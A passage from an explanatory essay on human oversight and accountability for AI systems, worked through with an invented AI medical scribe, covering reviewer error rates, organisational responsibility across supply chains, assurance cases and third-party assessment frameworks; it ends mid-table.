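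The two accounts largely fit together. An overseer gains epistemic access by monitoring and needs causal power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues treat willingness as part of the ability to act, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat intentions separately. Unwillingness is a common enough reason for inaction to justify the separation. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both papers, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

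Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness with responsibility, holding that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and that a morally responsible overseer with fitting intentions is effective. This is awkward for clinics that rely on signatures, because a doctor who had ten seconds to read a long note may have lacked epistemic access. In that case the doctor was not morally responsible for missing the error, but might still have to answer for signing a note they hadn't read. Sterz and colleagues point out that legal responsibility can differ. Overseers themselves seem to draw a similar connection. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one.

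An organisation can unintentionally damage several conditions at once. Time pressure reduces what overseers know and, in extreme cases, their power to act before an output takes effect. Role conflict affects their intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair scores. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Even accountability can backfire. Overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may let an output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it.

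Good design aims to make the desired behaviour easier. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers form their own judgement before they see the system's output, because seeing a number or phrase draws attention to whatever agrees with it. A doctor using an AI scribe, for example, could enter the drug and dose before the draft note appears. EDPS recommends training overseers on real examples of system failure, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, points towards giving them stimulating tasks and more autonomy. These ideas go further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which barely covers overseers' intentions and, as Sterz and colleagues observe, does not mention understanding a system's input. A scribe's input is the consultation, so nobody can check the note without knowing what was said there.

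### A worked example with 1,000 notes

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the search for bad outputs as signal detection, a way of analysing how well people pick out a signal from noise. The overseer sees many outputs, most of them sound, and has to decide which to question. The overseer can err by missing a bad output or by questioning a good one.

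The rates in this example are invented. Suppose an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes, 50 of which contain a serious error. An attentive reviewer catches 70% of the errors (35) and misses 15. The reviewer also needlessly queries 4% of the 950 sound notes (38). Late in the day, the reviewer's attention drops and they catch only 40% of the errors, so they miss 30, twice as many as before. They still open and sign every note and raise the same 38 needless queries, so a manager who counted signatures would see no change.

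Telling the reviewer to be more careful may not help as much as it seems. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell bad notes from good ones, from the threshold at which someone raises a query. In the standard model, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of errors caught, F is the share of sound notes queried, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The attentive reviewer has a d′ of about 2.3 and the tired one about 1.5. A reviewer can catch more errors without any gain in sensitivity by becoming more suspicious, but the needless queries multiply:

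| Reviewer (invented rates) | Errors caught | Errors let through | Sound notes queried | Share of queries that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 35 | 15 | 38 | 48% |
| Tired | 20 | 30 | 38 | 34% |
| Attentive and more suspicious | 45 | 5 | 152 | 23% |

With 152 needless queries, many doctors would probably go back to their old threshold within a week. To improve sensitivity itself, the practice has to change the conditions, through measures such as the transcript display and the longer appointments.

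More careful review takes time, though. If an extra minute per note raised the catch rate from 40% to 70%, it would take the practice 1,000 minutes to catch 15 more errors, or about 67 minutes each. That could be well worth it if the errors are wrong drugs, but a poor use of a doctor's time if they are misplaced headings. The vendor might achieve the same result more efficiently. If it halved the number of serious errors to 25, even the tired reviewer would miss only 15.

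That last figure holds only if the reviewer stays equally alert as errors become rarer, which is doubtful. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, partly because people can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. Airports counter a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable intervals and telling screeners at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS presents this as a model for human oversight in general. A medical practice that planted wrong drug names when it first tested its scribe could keep doing so in routine use, provided the software removes any the doctor misses before the note enters the record.

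### Why a second reviewer helps less than multiplication suggests

One remedy is to have two people read each note. If each misses 30% of the errors and they work independently, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so four or five of 50 errors would get through instead of 15. Cymek (2024) makes the same calculation in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but adds that people who check each other's work are rarely completely independent.

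Nuclear safety engineers have a formula for this. If the first person has missed an error, the chance that the second also misses it is

a + (1 − a)k

where k is the second person's ordinary miss rate and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With k at 30% and a at one half, which the engineers call high dependence, the second reviewer misses 65% of what the first one missed. About 10 of the 15 errors would remain.

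The values of *a* are poorly supported. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the method's creators assigned them without a documented technical basis, and that engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The paper's own estimates, from student operators on a simulated nuclear plant, ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depended on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and none involved people reading text. The formula shows how much dependence matters, but the figure of 10 errors is not a forecast for a clinic.

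Even if two reviewers of a scribe's notes both worked hard, their misses would probably be somewhat correlated because they trust the same draft. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are easy to see and every reviewer catches them. The other 20 are harder to see because they are omissions or fluent, plausible sentences, and each reviewer catches a quarter of them. One reviewer then catches 35 errors, the same 70% as before. The remaining 15 are all hard to see, so the second reviewer catches only about four of them and leaves 11.

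Adding a second reviewer can also reduce the effort people put in, but it can still be well worth doing. In one of Cymek's experiments, people searched noisy images for a hidden letter. Those who worked second and could see marks from an earlier inspection spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for those who worked first. Pairs still did better than people working alone, finding about six of nine targets in the last part of the experiment, compared with about three for a single person.

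A second reviewer should have a different starting point from the first. EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where one person confirms or challenges another's decision, from parallel review, where both judge without knowing what the other has decided. With an AI scribe, even parallel reviewers read the same polished text. It would help more if the second reviewer listened to the recording and wrote down the drugs, doses and main findings before opening the draft. This takes much more work than adding a second signature, so it makes sense to do it only for a sample of notes or for the riskiest ones.

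### The template filled in for a scribe

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template that developers, deployers and auditors can use to document oversight. Users first describe the task layer, then the people, technology and organisation in each layer of oversight, and finally how each layer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. They can leave out whatever doesn't apply.

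For the invented family practice in England, the task is to produce an accurate note soon after each consultation. The main risks are wrong drugs, missing symptoms and findings that nobody mentioned. The scribe drafts without help but has no power to sign. It is known to do badly with background noise and similar drug names. The doctor can edit or discard any draft, and works to a schedule set by the practice. The rest of the template might look like this:

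| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep serious errors out of each note | Find errors that recur across notes | Make sure the practice and the vendor meet their duties |
| Overseer | The doctor who saw the patient | The Clinical Safety Officer | The practice manager |
| Technology | Transcript beside the draft; an alert if the drug differs from the prescription | Record of corrections by drug, doctor and model version | Log of incidents, model changes and completed reviews |
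| Monitor | Every draft, before signing | Monthly, and after each model change | Quarterly, and after any serious incident |
| Assess risk | Could this error change the patient's care? | Is the error repeated, or concentrated in one group of patients? | Has anyone breached a legal or contractual duty? |
| Decide | Correct any serious error; discard the draft if the recording is incomplete | Suspend the scribe after two confirmed drug errors in a month | Escalate any model change made without notice |
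| Intervene | Edit or discard the draft and report the error | Switch the scribe off, restrict its use or obtain a fix | Demand a correction or end the contract |
| Likely weak point | A tired doctor trusts the draft | Doctors correct errors without reporting them | The records are complete but the reviews were careless |

The bottom row is the most informative. The systemic layer includes only the errors that doctors report or the software records, so if everyone in a practice fixes the drug name without reporting it, the scribe will appear excellent. Recording corrections automatically would solve part of this problem but would not reveal errors that nobody noticed. For those, the practice needs planted errors or an independent comparison with recordings.

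The alert in the real-time column resembles a system that Jerry, Moreno and Martínez built for medication instructions (*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, 2026). Automated checks compare the generated text with structured data on dose, timing and route. If the two conflict, a person must review the text before release. Supervisors also track the number of alerts for signs that the system is getting worse. Jerry and colleagues report no user study. The approach also needs a reliable record to compare against. If the scribe fills in both the prescription and the note, both may contain the same wrong drug, and no alert will appear.

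### What happened when researchers tried the template

Small teams of the framework's co-authors filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and diagnostic radiology. In the hiring case, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound can cause transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores.

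Writing down who would oversee this system and when they would act revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each of two designated overseers assumes that the other will deal with a problem. In the completed template, a hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches group-level measures that include fairness, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the scoring, but the template relies on everyone's training and discretion and sets no threshold at which either must do so. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the case needed clearer roles and accountability. The scribe's template provides this clarity by naming one person who must switch the system off after two confirmed drug errors.

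Finding such a gap on paper is much better than finding it after an applicant complains. But the trials tested only whether the template was practical and helped people think. The teams did not compare organisations that used it with others that didn't, or measure whether it reduced harm. The people who filled in the template had also helped create the framework, so an overworked practice manager might get less out of it. Evidence is similarly limited in the wider field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as either largely conceptual or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

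The lack of outcome data matters because the view is hard to refute. Whenever oversight fails, a supporter can reply that one of the conditions must have been missing, and vague words in the definitions, such as "sufficient" and "fitting", make this reply easy. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by pointing out, correctly, that different systems need different degrees of knowledge and control. An organisation can still commit to a testable prediction in advance. The practice might predict that doctors with the new screen and an extra minute will catch at least 70% of planted drug errors, and then test whether they do.

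Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that good design may not be enough in some cases. People are poor at long periods of passive monitoring, and relying on AI can erode the expertise that overseers need. For systems with several interacting agents, real-time oversight may be infeasible, and guardrails set before deployment may have to partly replace it. They also note the criticism that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

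EDPS says human oversight should complement a sound system and never excuse deploying a defective one. If the practice's doctors still miss half the planted errors when they have the transcript, the time and the authority to reject a draft, the practice could restrict the scribe to consultations where mistakes do less damage, or wait for a version that makes fewer mistakes.

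## The case for holding organisations responsible

A medical practice can restrict its AI scribe or wait for a better version, which the doctor reading the draft has no power to do. For this reason, some regulators and researchers think that securing a system depends on making the organisations that can change it answer for how it performs, whether or not a person reviews each output. Reviewers may still be worth paying for, but the organisation that relies on them stays responsible when they miss something.

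People who hold this view can accept most of what Gaube, Sterz and their colleagues wrote about overseers' needs. They would add that overseers depend on an employer or a supplier for time, training, a usable screen and the authority to reject a draft.

### What financial regulators have said

Financial regulators have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, published by the trade publication Risk.net in May 2026. They said financial institutions must instead allocate responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before the technology arrived. One copy of the article attributes this to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally.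 Another copy names the Bank and IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators. In either case, the officials' remarks are not binding.

Suppose a bank uses generative AI to draft replies to complaints, and a clerk approves each one. If the bank wrongly rejects hundreds of complaints, it can't defend itself by pointing to the clerk's approvals. Somebody senior has to answer for how the bank handles complaints, which includes the choice of model, the number of clerks and the share of replies that are wrong.

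*Agents of change*, a speech given the following month by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, supports a narrower claim (Breeden, 2026). Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all the actions of AI agents that trade and make payments "is unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks "may be needed". This argument concerns feasibility and has little bearing on a scribe, because a doctor can look at every note before signing it, but the objection Risk.net reported would still apply.

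The FSB consulted in June 2026 on 12 practices for financial institutions. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four concern organisation-wide governance, including the "pivotal role" of the board and senior management. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation from July, calls the practices a reference for boards and says they are not intended to set an international standard. The Bank of Japan announced the final report in October.

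Banks and insurers have moved in the same direction. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) recounts three meetings in late 2025 at which participants said that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Firms pay for reviewers, so they have an interest in needing fewer of them. But they aren't abandoning review altogether. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry members say a human in the loop may not be practical in all contexts, yet one of their working groups still lists it among the features that make a system explainable and transparent.

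### Responsibility should follow control and knowledge

The argument for holding organisations responsible is that it gives them an incentive to fix faults. A company that can fix a fault has little reason to spend money on it if it never has to answer for it. If a doctor has to answer for the fault instead, they can't fix it and can only read more carefully or stop using the product. But even a company with the power and incentive to fix a fault will do nothing if nobody tells it about the problem.

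Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, state more formally that accountability must stay with at least one agent who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. A generative model can influence results but has no such understanding, so they conclude that this agent has to be human. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, give an example that fails this condition. Several chatbots counsel clients in parallel, and a single therapist takes over when one of them produces a response from a list of red flags. The therapist is responsible when something goes wrong but has little power to prevent it.

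A responsibility map helps check for such mismatches. It lists each part of the system that somebody can change, such as the model version, the model's instructions, the screen layout and the length of appointments. For each part, it records who can technically change it and who answers for it. An organisation chart is a poor substitute because it can name someone who is unable to make the change. For example, a hospital might list its head of IT as responsible for the scribe's model version, when only the scribe company can select the version and only the model developer can alter it. One way to test the map is to ask each named person to make the change. If they need another company to do it, the map needs correcting.

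Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, offers regulators four principles for deciding who should answer for what:

- Transparency: what information can each party provide so that others can identify and address risks?
- Incentivisation: who has the best incentives to address a risk, and how can regulators strengthen them without making the fix needlessly expensive?
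- Efficacy: who is in the best position to deal with the risk, alone or with others?
- Accountability: what responsibilities can contracts assign, and where do contracts fall short?

When a company uses somebody else's model through an API, an interface for sending it requests, efficacy is the main reason for holding the developer responsible. Only the developer controls the model's data and architecture, so only the developer can correct it. Brown therefore suggests that a regulator could make the developer primarily responsible for identifying and addressing risks. Other duties belong to the companies that deploy the system. Brown cites European civil society groups who argued that these companies are best placed to arrange human oversight and to test the system for their particular use, because they are closest to that use.

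### What has to pass along the chain

Responsibility can depend on what each organisation knows only if organisations share information. Developers have to tell those downstream about a model's limits, its test results and any changes to it, and those downstream have to report faults and incidents to whoever can fix them. Brown cites a proposal from Stanford researchers that users should be able to report a model's failures publicly, as programmers report software bugs, and that developers should tell everyone downstream when they update or retire a model. Notifying everyone is hard if people can download the model without telling the developer.

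Information also loses detail as it passes along the chain. A model developer might document that its model sometimes replaces unclear words with common ones. The scribe company might shorten this to "drafts may contain errors", and the hospital might reduce it to "always check your note" on a training slide. The warning that reaches the doctor then doesn't explain where to look. In the other direction, a doctor might report that the scribe has written the wrong drug again, and a help desk might close the ticket because the doctor has already corrected the note.

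Brown also warns that publishing information does not ensure that anyone will act on it, which is why the principles include incentives. Some information is useful only if it was saved at the time. Brown points to research suggesting that the most important accountability mechanism for AI may be a time-stamped snapshot of the system when the harm occurred.

### One wrong drug, traced through five parties

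In this invented case, a hospital doctor prescribes hydralazine, but an AI scribe records hydroxyzine in the note. The scribe's speech recognition had produced a garbled word, and its language model replaced it with a plausible drug name. The previous version usually marked such words as unclear. The model developer had released an update nine days earlier, and the scribe company's software had switched to it automatically.

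| Party | What it could know | What it could change | Record it should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That the new version guesses at garbled words more often | The model; how long the old version stays available | Changes between versions, test results, known limits, customers notified |
| Scribe company | That drug names matter; how the new version handles similar ones; faults at every hospital it serves | Which version it uses, the instructions to the model, the date of the switch | The version behind each note, tests for each version, fault reports and fixes |
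| Hospital | Its wards, accents, workloads and local test results | Where staff may use the scribe, the time for review, the contract, how long it keeps recordings | Approved uses, contract, local tests, who can suspend the scribe |
| Safety officer | Reports from different doctors that show the same swap | The hazard log; the scribe's use, if the hospital has delegated that power | Each report, its date and what happened next |
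| Doctor | What was said in this consultation | This note | The correction and the report |

Only the scribe company both knew that the product would write drug names and could have delayed the update, so it is the first to be held responsible for the swap. The model developer is responsible for any failure to announce the change, and the hospital for accepting a contract that let the product change without notice. The doctor, who knew the most about this consultation, had the least control over the next one. On this view, the doctor is still responsible for the note, but only for reading it as carefully as the hospital's conditions allowed.

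The scale of the fault also matters. Suppose 100 hospitals use this scribe and each gets two such notes a week. If doctors catch 70% of them, 60 of the 200 wrong notes each week stay in patients' records. The company could have prevented all 200 by testing similar drug names before switching.

Different facts would change who is responsible. If the company had warned against using the scribe on noisy wards and the hospital had used it there anyway, the hospital would be held responsible first. If three doctors had reported the swap and the safety officer, who had the power to suspend the scribe, had not read the reports, much of the responsibility would be the officer's.

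### Turning a gap into a written requirement

A trace like this one is made after the error, but Mao and colleagues propose a method for finding gaps in responsibility before the software is built.

The analyst first describes the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. Rating each as high or low gives four patterns, and the analyst can add other factors, such as the sensitivity of the data. Second, the analyst describes each person's role by their authority and how they interact with the system. Five roles are common: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor. Third, the analyst pairs the system's pattern with each role, which Mao and colleagues write as G = P × R, where G is the set of possible gaps, P the pattern and R the roles. Four patterns and five roles make a table of 20 potential gaps. Finally, the analyst turns each relevant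 gap into a goal, identifies obstacles to achieving it, and writes requirements to remove them.

The worked example is an assistant that reviews contracts at a law firm. It works with little human control or visible reasoning, and mistakes are expensive. A paralegal approves its suggestions without being able to trace the evidence for them, which is an "accountability gap". A senior lawyer supervises the process but cannot see how the assistant reaches its suggestions, which is an "ownership gap" because nobody clearly answers for the outcome. The method produces four requirements. The assistant must show its sources, a confidence indicator and a short explanation for each suggestion, and must keep detailed logs. The paralegal must verify the evidence before approving a change, and the senior lawyer must periodically audit the logs.

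These requirements are much more specific than "ensure human oversight". But two of the four add work for people already in the loop, and none gives them time to do it. The example also assigns the assistant the goal of supplying evidence. Software can't be held accountable, as Mao and colleagues' premise implies, so the requirement should name the company behind the assistant. For the scribe, a better version might read: "The scribe company shall not move the hospital to a new model version until that version has passed the agreed drug-name test, and shall send the safety officer the results ten working days before the change."

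Mao and colleagues tried the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, on two hospital scenarios. In one, a doctor and an assistant worked out a treatment plan together. In the other, a system sent follow-up summaries to discharged patients without anyone approving each message. Two experts scored the requirements out of five without knowing which method had produced them. The average score for consistency rose from 3.67 with an ordinary method to 4.46 with the new one, but completeness barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.67. The method seems to make requirements more consistent without finding many more of them, which is a limitation when the danger is a gap that nobody noticed. Participants also appear to have used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The trial assessed only written requirements, so it can't show whether the resulting software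 would be safer.

### Why language models make accountability continuous

Any map or set of requirements describes the system as it was on the day somebody wrote it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that large language models have made accountability distributed and continuous. A framework they co-wrote in 2021 centred on the team that developed an application, which was reasonable when that team controlled most of what mattered. Developers now often depend on models that other companies revise without a published schedule.

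They propose three changes to the framework. It should cover the whole supply chain and hold each layer accountable for its own contribution. Organisations should keep monitoring outcomes after deployment, because a system can do well in tests but behave unpredictably in use. Users should also bear some responsibility, for example if they deliberately bypass safeguards, but this should not shift blame away from developers.

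Percy and d'Avila Garcez give the hypothetical example of a security tool that analyses public communications and gradually expands from looking for specific threats to monitoring whole populations. The platform may detect the unusual pattern of use, the model's developer may have documented the model's tendency to infer people's politics, and the company that assembled the tool may notice that its use has changed. No single audit would necessarily cover all three. Percy and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that such monitoring would be hard to engineer.

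They also call accountability "composable", meaning that assurance about each layer passes along the chain through documents, certificates and contracts. This part of the argument is weaker, because components that each work as intended can still cause harm together, and somebody has to answer for the combination. The speech recognition in the traced case may have been within its stated error rate, and guessing at a garbled word is often helpful in a general model. Both suppliers could show that they had met their specifications even though the patient's record contained the wrong drug.

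### If everyone is responsible, perhaps nobody is

Critics can reasonably say that a chain of responsible parties gives each party someone else to blame. Brown cites interviews in which 27 AI practitioners consistently acknowledged harms but regarded dealing with them as someone else's job, almost always elsewhere in the chain. The problem also occurs within a single organisation. In its response to the FSB's consultation, the firm MSP Advisory observed that the draft keeps institutions accountable for AI they did not build but never settles which named person holds that accountability. In a February 2026 speech, ECB Banking Supervision said that banks still have work to do on this and called for "clear and unambiguous accountability for AI-driven decisions".

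Holding one party responsible doesn't reduce the responsibility of the others. The hospital can answer to the patient for the whole note, while the scribe company answers to the hospital for its product and the model developer answers to the scribe company for the model. The patient then needs to find only one of them. Inside the hospital, one named person should answer for the entire process, including the places where one supplier's product meets another's. That person needs a budget and the power to suspend the scribe. Otherwise they would be in the doctor's position, held responsible for problems they can't fix.

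This answers the objection, at least in theory, but contracts and courts largely determine whether the party at the end of the chain can recover anything from those further up.

### Answering for a model the hospital cannot inspect

A harder objection to holding the hospital responsible for the whole note is that it can't examine the model. According to the Bank of England's consortium minutes, even large financial firms complain of limited transparency from outside AI providers and of models that can be updated independently of the rest of the system.

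Part of the reply is that an organisation can answer for a system's results without understanding how the system works. Participants in the Bank's roundtables thought the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for complex AI. A consortium working group suggested four steps for when a system stops behaving as expected: identify the type of failure, detect it through observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. For the scribe, the signal might be a rise in corrections to drug names. The evidence would be the recording, the draft and the model version, and the control would be to switch back to the previous model.

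But local monitoring is slow to reveal rare faults. If a swap occurs once in 10,000 notes, a practice that writes 500 notes a week will get one about every 20 weeks, and its doctors may not notice it. The scribe company could see the pattern much sooner, provided that its customers report what they find. The hospital therefore needs a contract that gives it what it can't discover alone. Besides notice of model changes and a record of the version behind each note, useful terms would include:

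- test results for the hospital's own uses before any change of model;
- the right to stay on the old version for a fixed period;
- a deadline for investigating reported faults, and a duty to warn other customers;
- equivalent promises from the company's own suppliers;
- help with leaving, including a way to find every note that a faulty version drafted.

A large hospital group might obtain these terms, but a family practice probably won't. Suppliers are often bigger than their customers, and Brown notes that small firms may have little ability to negotiate. Even regulated financial firms told the Bank that negotiations were slow because AI providers were not always familiar with their compliance requirements. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for providers. A public buyer could do something similar for health care. Supply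 Ontario, for instance, could have required suppliers to accept such terms before joining its list, so that no clinic had to bargain for them.

Where bargaining fails, regulators can place duties directly on the upstream developer. The EU's amended Article 25 does some of this for high-risk systems, though its duty to cooperate may be easy to avoid. Brown adds that a regulator needs the legal power to impose such duties, and that many developers may be outside a British regulator's jurisdiction. Because a model developer can't foresee everything its customers will build, it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for every wrong drug name in every product. It can fairly be held responsible for what it controls: disclosing known weaknesses, announcing changes, keeping old versions available for a while and fixing reported faults.

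A hospital that can get neither contract terms nor legal protection can still decide on its own not to buy the scribe, or to stop using it. But stopping may get harder over time. Some participants in the Bank's roundtables expected that an AI provider would become harder to replace as firms built its models into agents throughout their core business. A hospital should therefore agree on how to leave before it starts using the scribe.

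## The case for structured arguments and independent checks

A hospital that has assigned reviewers, named a responsible manager and negotiated a good contract may still be unable to explain why its AI scribe is safe enough to use. The reviewers may be missing most of the errors, and the manager may be relying on the vendor's word. Some people in safety engineering and accountancy therefore also want a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and an outsider with enough access to test that argument.

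Cockburn (2026) writes in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, "Testing alone is not an argument." Neither is a risk register or a pile of policies. Someone has to combine the evidence into a case for a specific context. On this view, reviewers and named managers still matter, because the share of errors that reviewers catch becomes part of the evidence and the manager has to defend the argument.

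### Claims, arguments and evidence

In an assurance case, arguments connect the evidence to claims such as "doctors correct most wrong drug names before signing". Authors can easily leave out the argument because they usually find it obvious. They divide a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health services and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram so that readers can see which claims would lose support if a test proved unreliable.

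AI mainly changes the evidence. An engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear, but nobody can work out from a language model's internal numbers how often it will write "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine". According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), evidence about such opaque systems has to come from observing their behaviour. The paper also describes a newer type of argument, the inability argument, in which a developer tries to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. A scribe company can't argue this way, because its product can write the wrong drug. Its argument has to cover how often that happens and who would notice.

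### A small case for the scribe

Suppose a family practice produces 500 notes a week, or about 26,000 a year, and its assurance case has this top claim: "In face-to-face consultations in English at this practice, with the current model version, no more than 3 signed notes in 10,000 name the wrong drug." Three subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe drafts no more than 1 note in 1,000 with the wrong drug | The vendor ran 3,000 recorded consultations and found no wrong drugs | A scribe with a worse error rate would probably have made at least one mistake |
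| Doctors correct at least 70% of wrong drugs before signing | Every note has a doctor's signature | A doctor who signed a note has read it |
| The practice would notice within a month if wrong drugs became ten times as common, and would switch the scribe off | The software logs every drug name a doctor changes, and staff have rehearsed the switch-off | Corrections would rise from one or two a month to about fifteen |

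The figure in the top claim comes from the first two subclaims. If 1 draft in 1,000 is wrong and doctors miss 30% of those, 3 signed notes in 10,000 are wrong, or about eight a year. The third subclaim is meant to ensure that someone notices if the figure gets much worse.

The vendor's test has to be large. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 recordings would have about a 5% chance of showing no errors (0.999^3,000). A practice could make fifty recordings in its own rooms, but even if none contained an error, they would rule out only error rates above about 6%. The practice therefore depends on the vendor for this evidence, but it can check whether the vendor's recordings include accents and drug names like its own.

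Now an outside assessor asks how long each draft was open on the screen. The log shows that doctors signed 300 of last week's 500 notes within five seconds of opening them. A signature proves only that somebody signed, so the signatures no longer support the second subclaim. The subclaim could still be true, since a doctor might catch a wrong drug at a glance, but the case no longer gives a reason to believe it. Safety engineers call this kind of attack a defeater.

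Without the second subclaim, the case supports an error rate no lower than 1 in 1,000 signed notes, or about 26 wrong drugs a year instead of eight. The third subclaim is also weaker, because the log counts only the errors that doctors correct. A month with few logged errors could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them. Two of the three subclaims depended on the same untested assumption, which is much easier to see once the practice has written the argument down.

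The practice could replace the signatures with a better test. For example, it could plant 100 wrong drug names in drafts during ordinary clinics and find that doctors catch 80 of them. The assessor might then object that planted errors are easier to spot than the scribe's own, and the practice could respond by copying its next set from real fault reports. This exchange continues until the assessor has no serious objections left or the practice decides that the remaining doubt is too great.

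No test can settle whether eight wrong drugs a year is acceptable. The practice could compare that figure with the number of errors in notes its doctors typed themselves, and it should record who accepted the risk and why.

### When the model changes

Cockburn wants assurance cases to change along with models, workflows and environments. To allow this, the practice labels each piece of evidence with the model version and the conditions under which it was collected. When the vendor announces an update, the Clinical Safety Officer can find everything that refers to the old version.

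The vendor has to run its 3,000 recordings again. The planted-error test may need repeating too, even though the doctors haven't changed. In the hydralazine case, the new version guessed at garbled words that the old one had marked as unclear. Doctors who caught 80% of the old errors might catch far fewer of the new ones. Until the results are in, the practice should stay on the old version or accept that its top claim has no support.

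An assurance case can also become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. If the practice shortens its appointments by a minute, the planted-error result no longer reflects the conditions in which doctors work.

If a vendor updates its model every month, the case could become too much work to keep up to date. Vendors can automate the test on recordings, but the planted-error test takes doctors' time. A practice might reserve it for updates that change the kind of mistake the scribe makes, although somebody has to look at the new errors to find out which updates do. Fewer updates would be simpler, provided the vendor still fixes serious faults quickly.

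### The Carnegie Mellon framework

An assurance case covers only the dangers its author has thought of. The invented case above, for example, has no claim about omissions, although Ontario's test found some. A standard set of questions makes such gaps less likely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, provides such a set for outside assessors.

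Kim and colleagues take their terms from accountancy. In their usage, an audit examines a system's results, usually after deployment, to find faults and rule violations. Assurance also examines the process behind those results, continues throughout the system's life and aims to help the organisation improve. An audit can be one part of assurance. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole activity, and US law doesn't make this distinction either.

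The framework has four components. The first is a responsibility assignment matrix, which lists six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. It shows how involved each group should be at each stage, from deciding what problem the system should solve to monitoring it in use. The assessor finds a named person for each group and uses the matrix to decide what to ask them about.

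The assessor's questions come from the interview protocol. For an AI scribe, an assessor might ask a doctor what happened after they last reported that it had recorded the wrong drug, and then ask the vendor how it handles such reports. If the vendor describes a prompt investigation and the doctor never heard back, the assessor has found a discrepancy that neither interview would have revealed alone. The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documentation, so the findings don't depend entirely on interviews.

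The third component is a maturity matrix, a guide for scoring each topic separately on process and outcome as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today. The outcome is lagging if the old way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. A medical practice could score well on process because it consulted all its doctors, but badly on outcome because the AI scribe still slows them down.

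Finally, a report template turns the scores into one of four overall grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but evidence of best practice is lacking.
4. The system meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

The report also recommends improvements, which the assessor takes from the next level up in the matrix. At the next visit, the assessor checks whether the organisation has made them and, if not, what prevented it.

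The matrix applies the same topics, with equal weight, to every kind of system. This makes systems easier to compare, but a scribe that writes the wrong drug has a more serious problem than one with a poorly documented purpose. Kim and colleagues also don't try to show that a better process causes better outcomes, which they say would take long studies across many fields. A good grade is therefore weaker than an argument about a particular danger. A practice could use the matrix to find topics it has overlooked, then write claims about the ones that could hurt patients.

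Kim and colleagues also define "third party" rather loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include a colleague from another department. The rest of the paper contrasts third-party work with internal review, so this is probably a matter of wording, but an organisation that wanted an easy assessment could exploit it. Kim and colleagues have so far tried the framework on two systems, neither of which is a scribe.

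### Outside checks on the largest developers

US rules on outside checks concern the developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models rather than the companies that build products on them.

| Measure | Outside check | Legal force and date |
|---|---|---|
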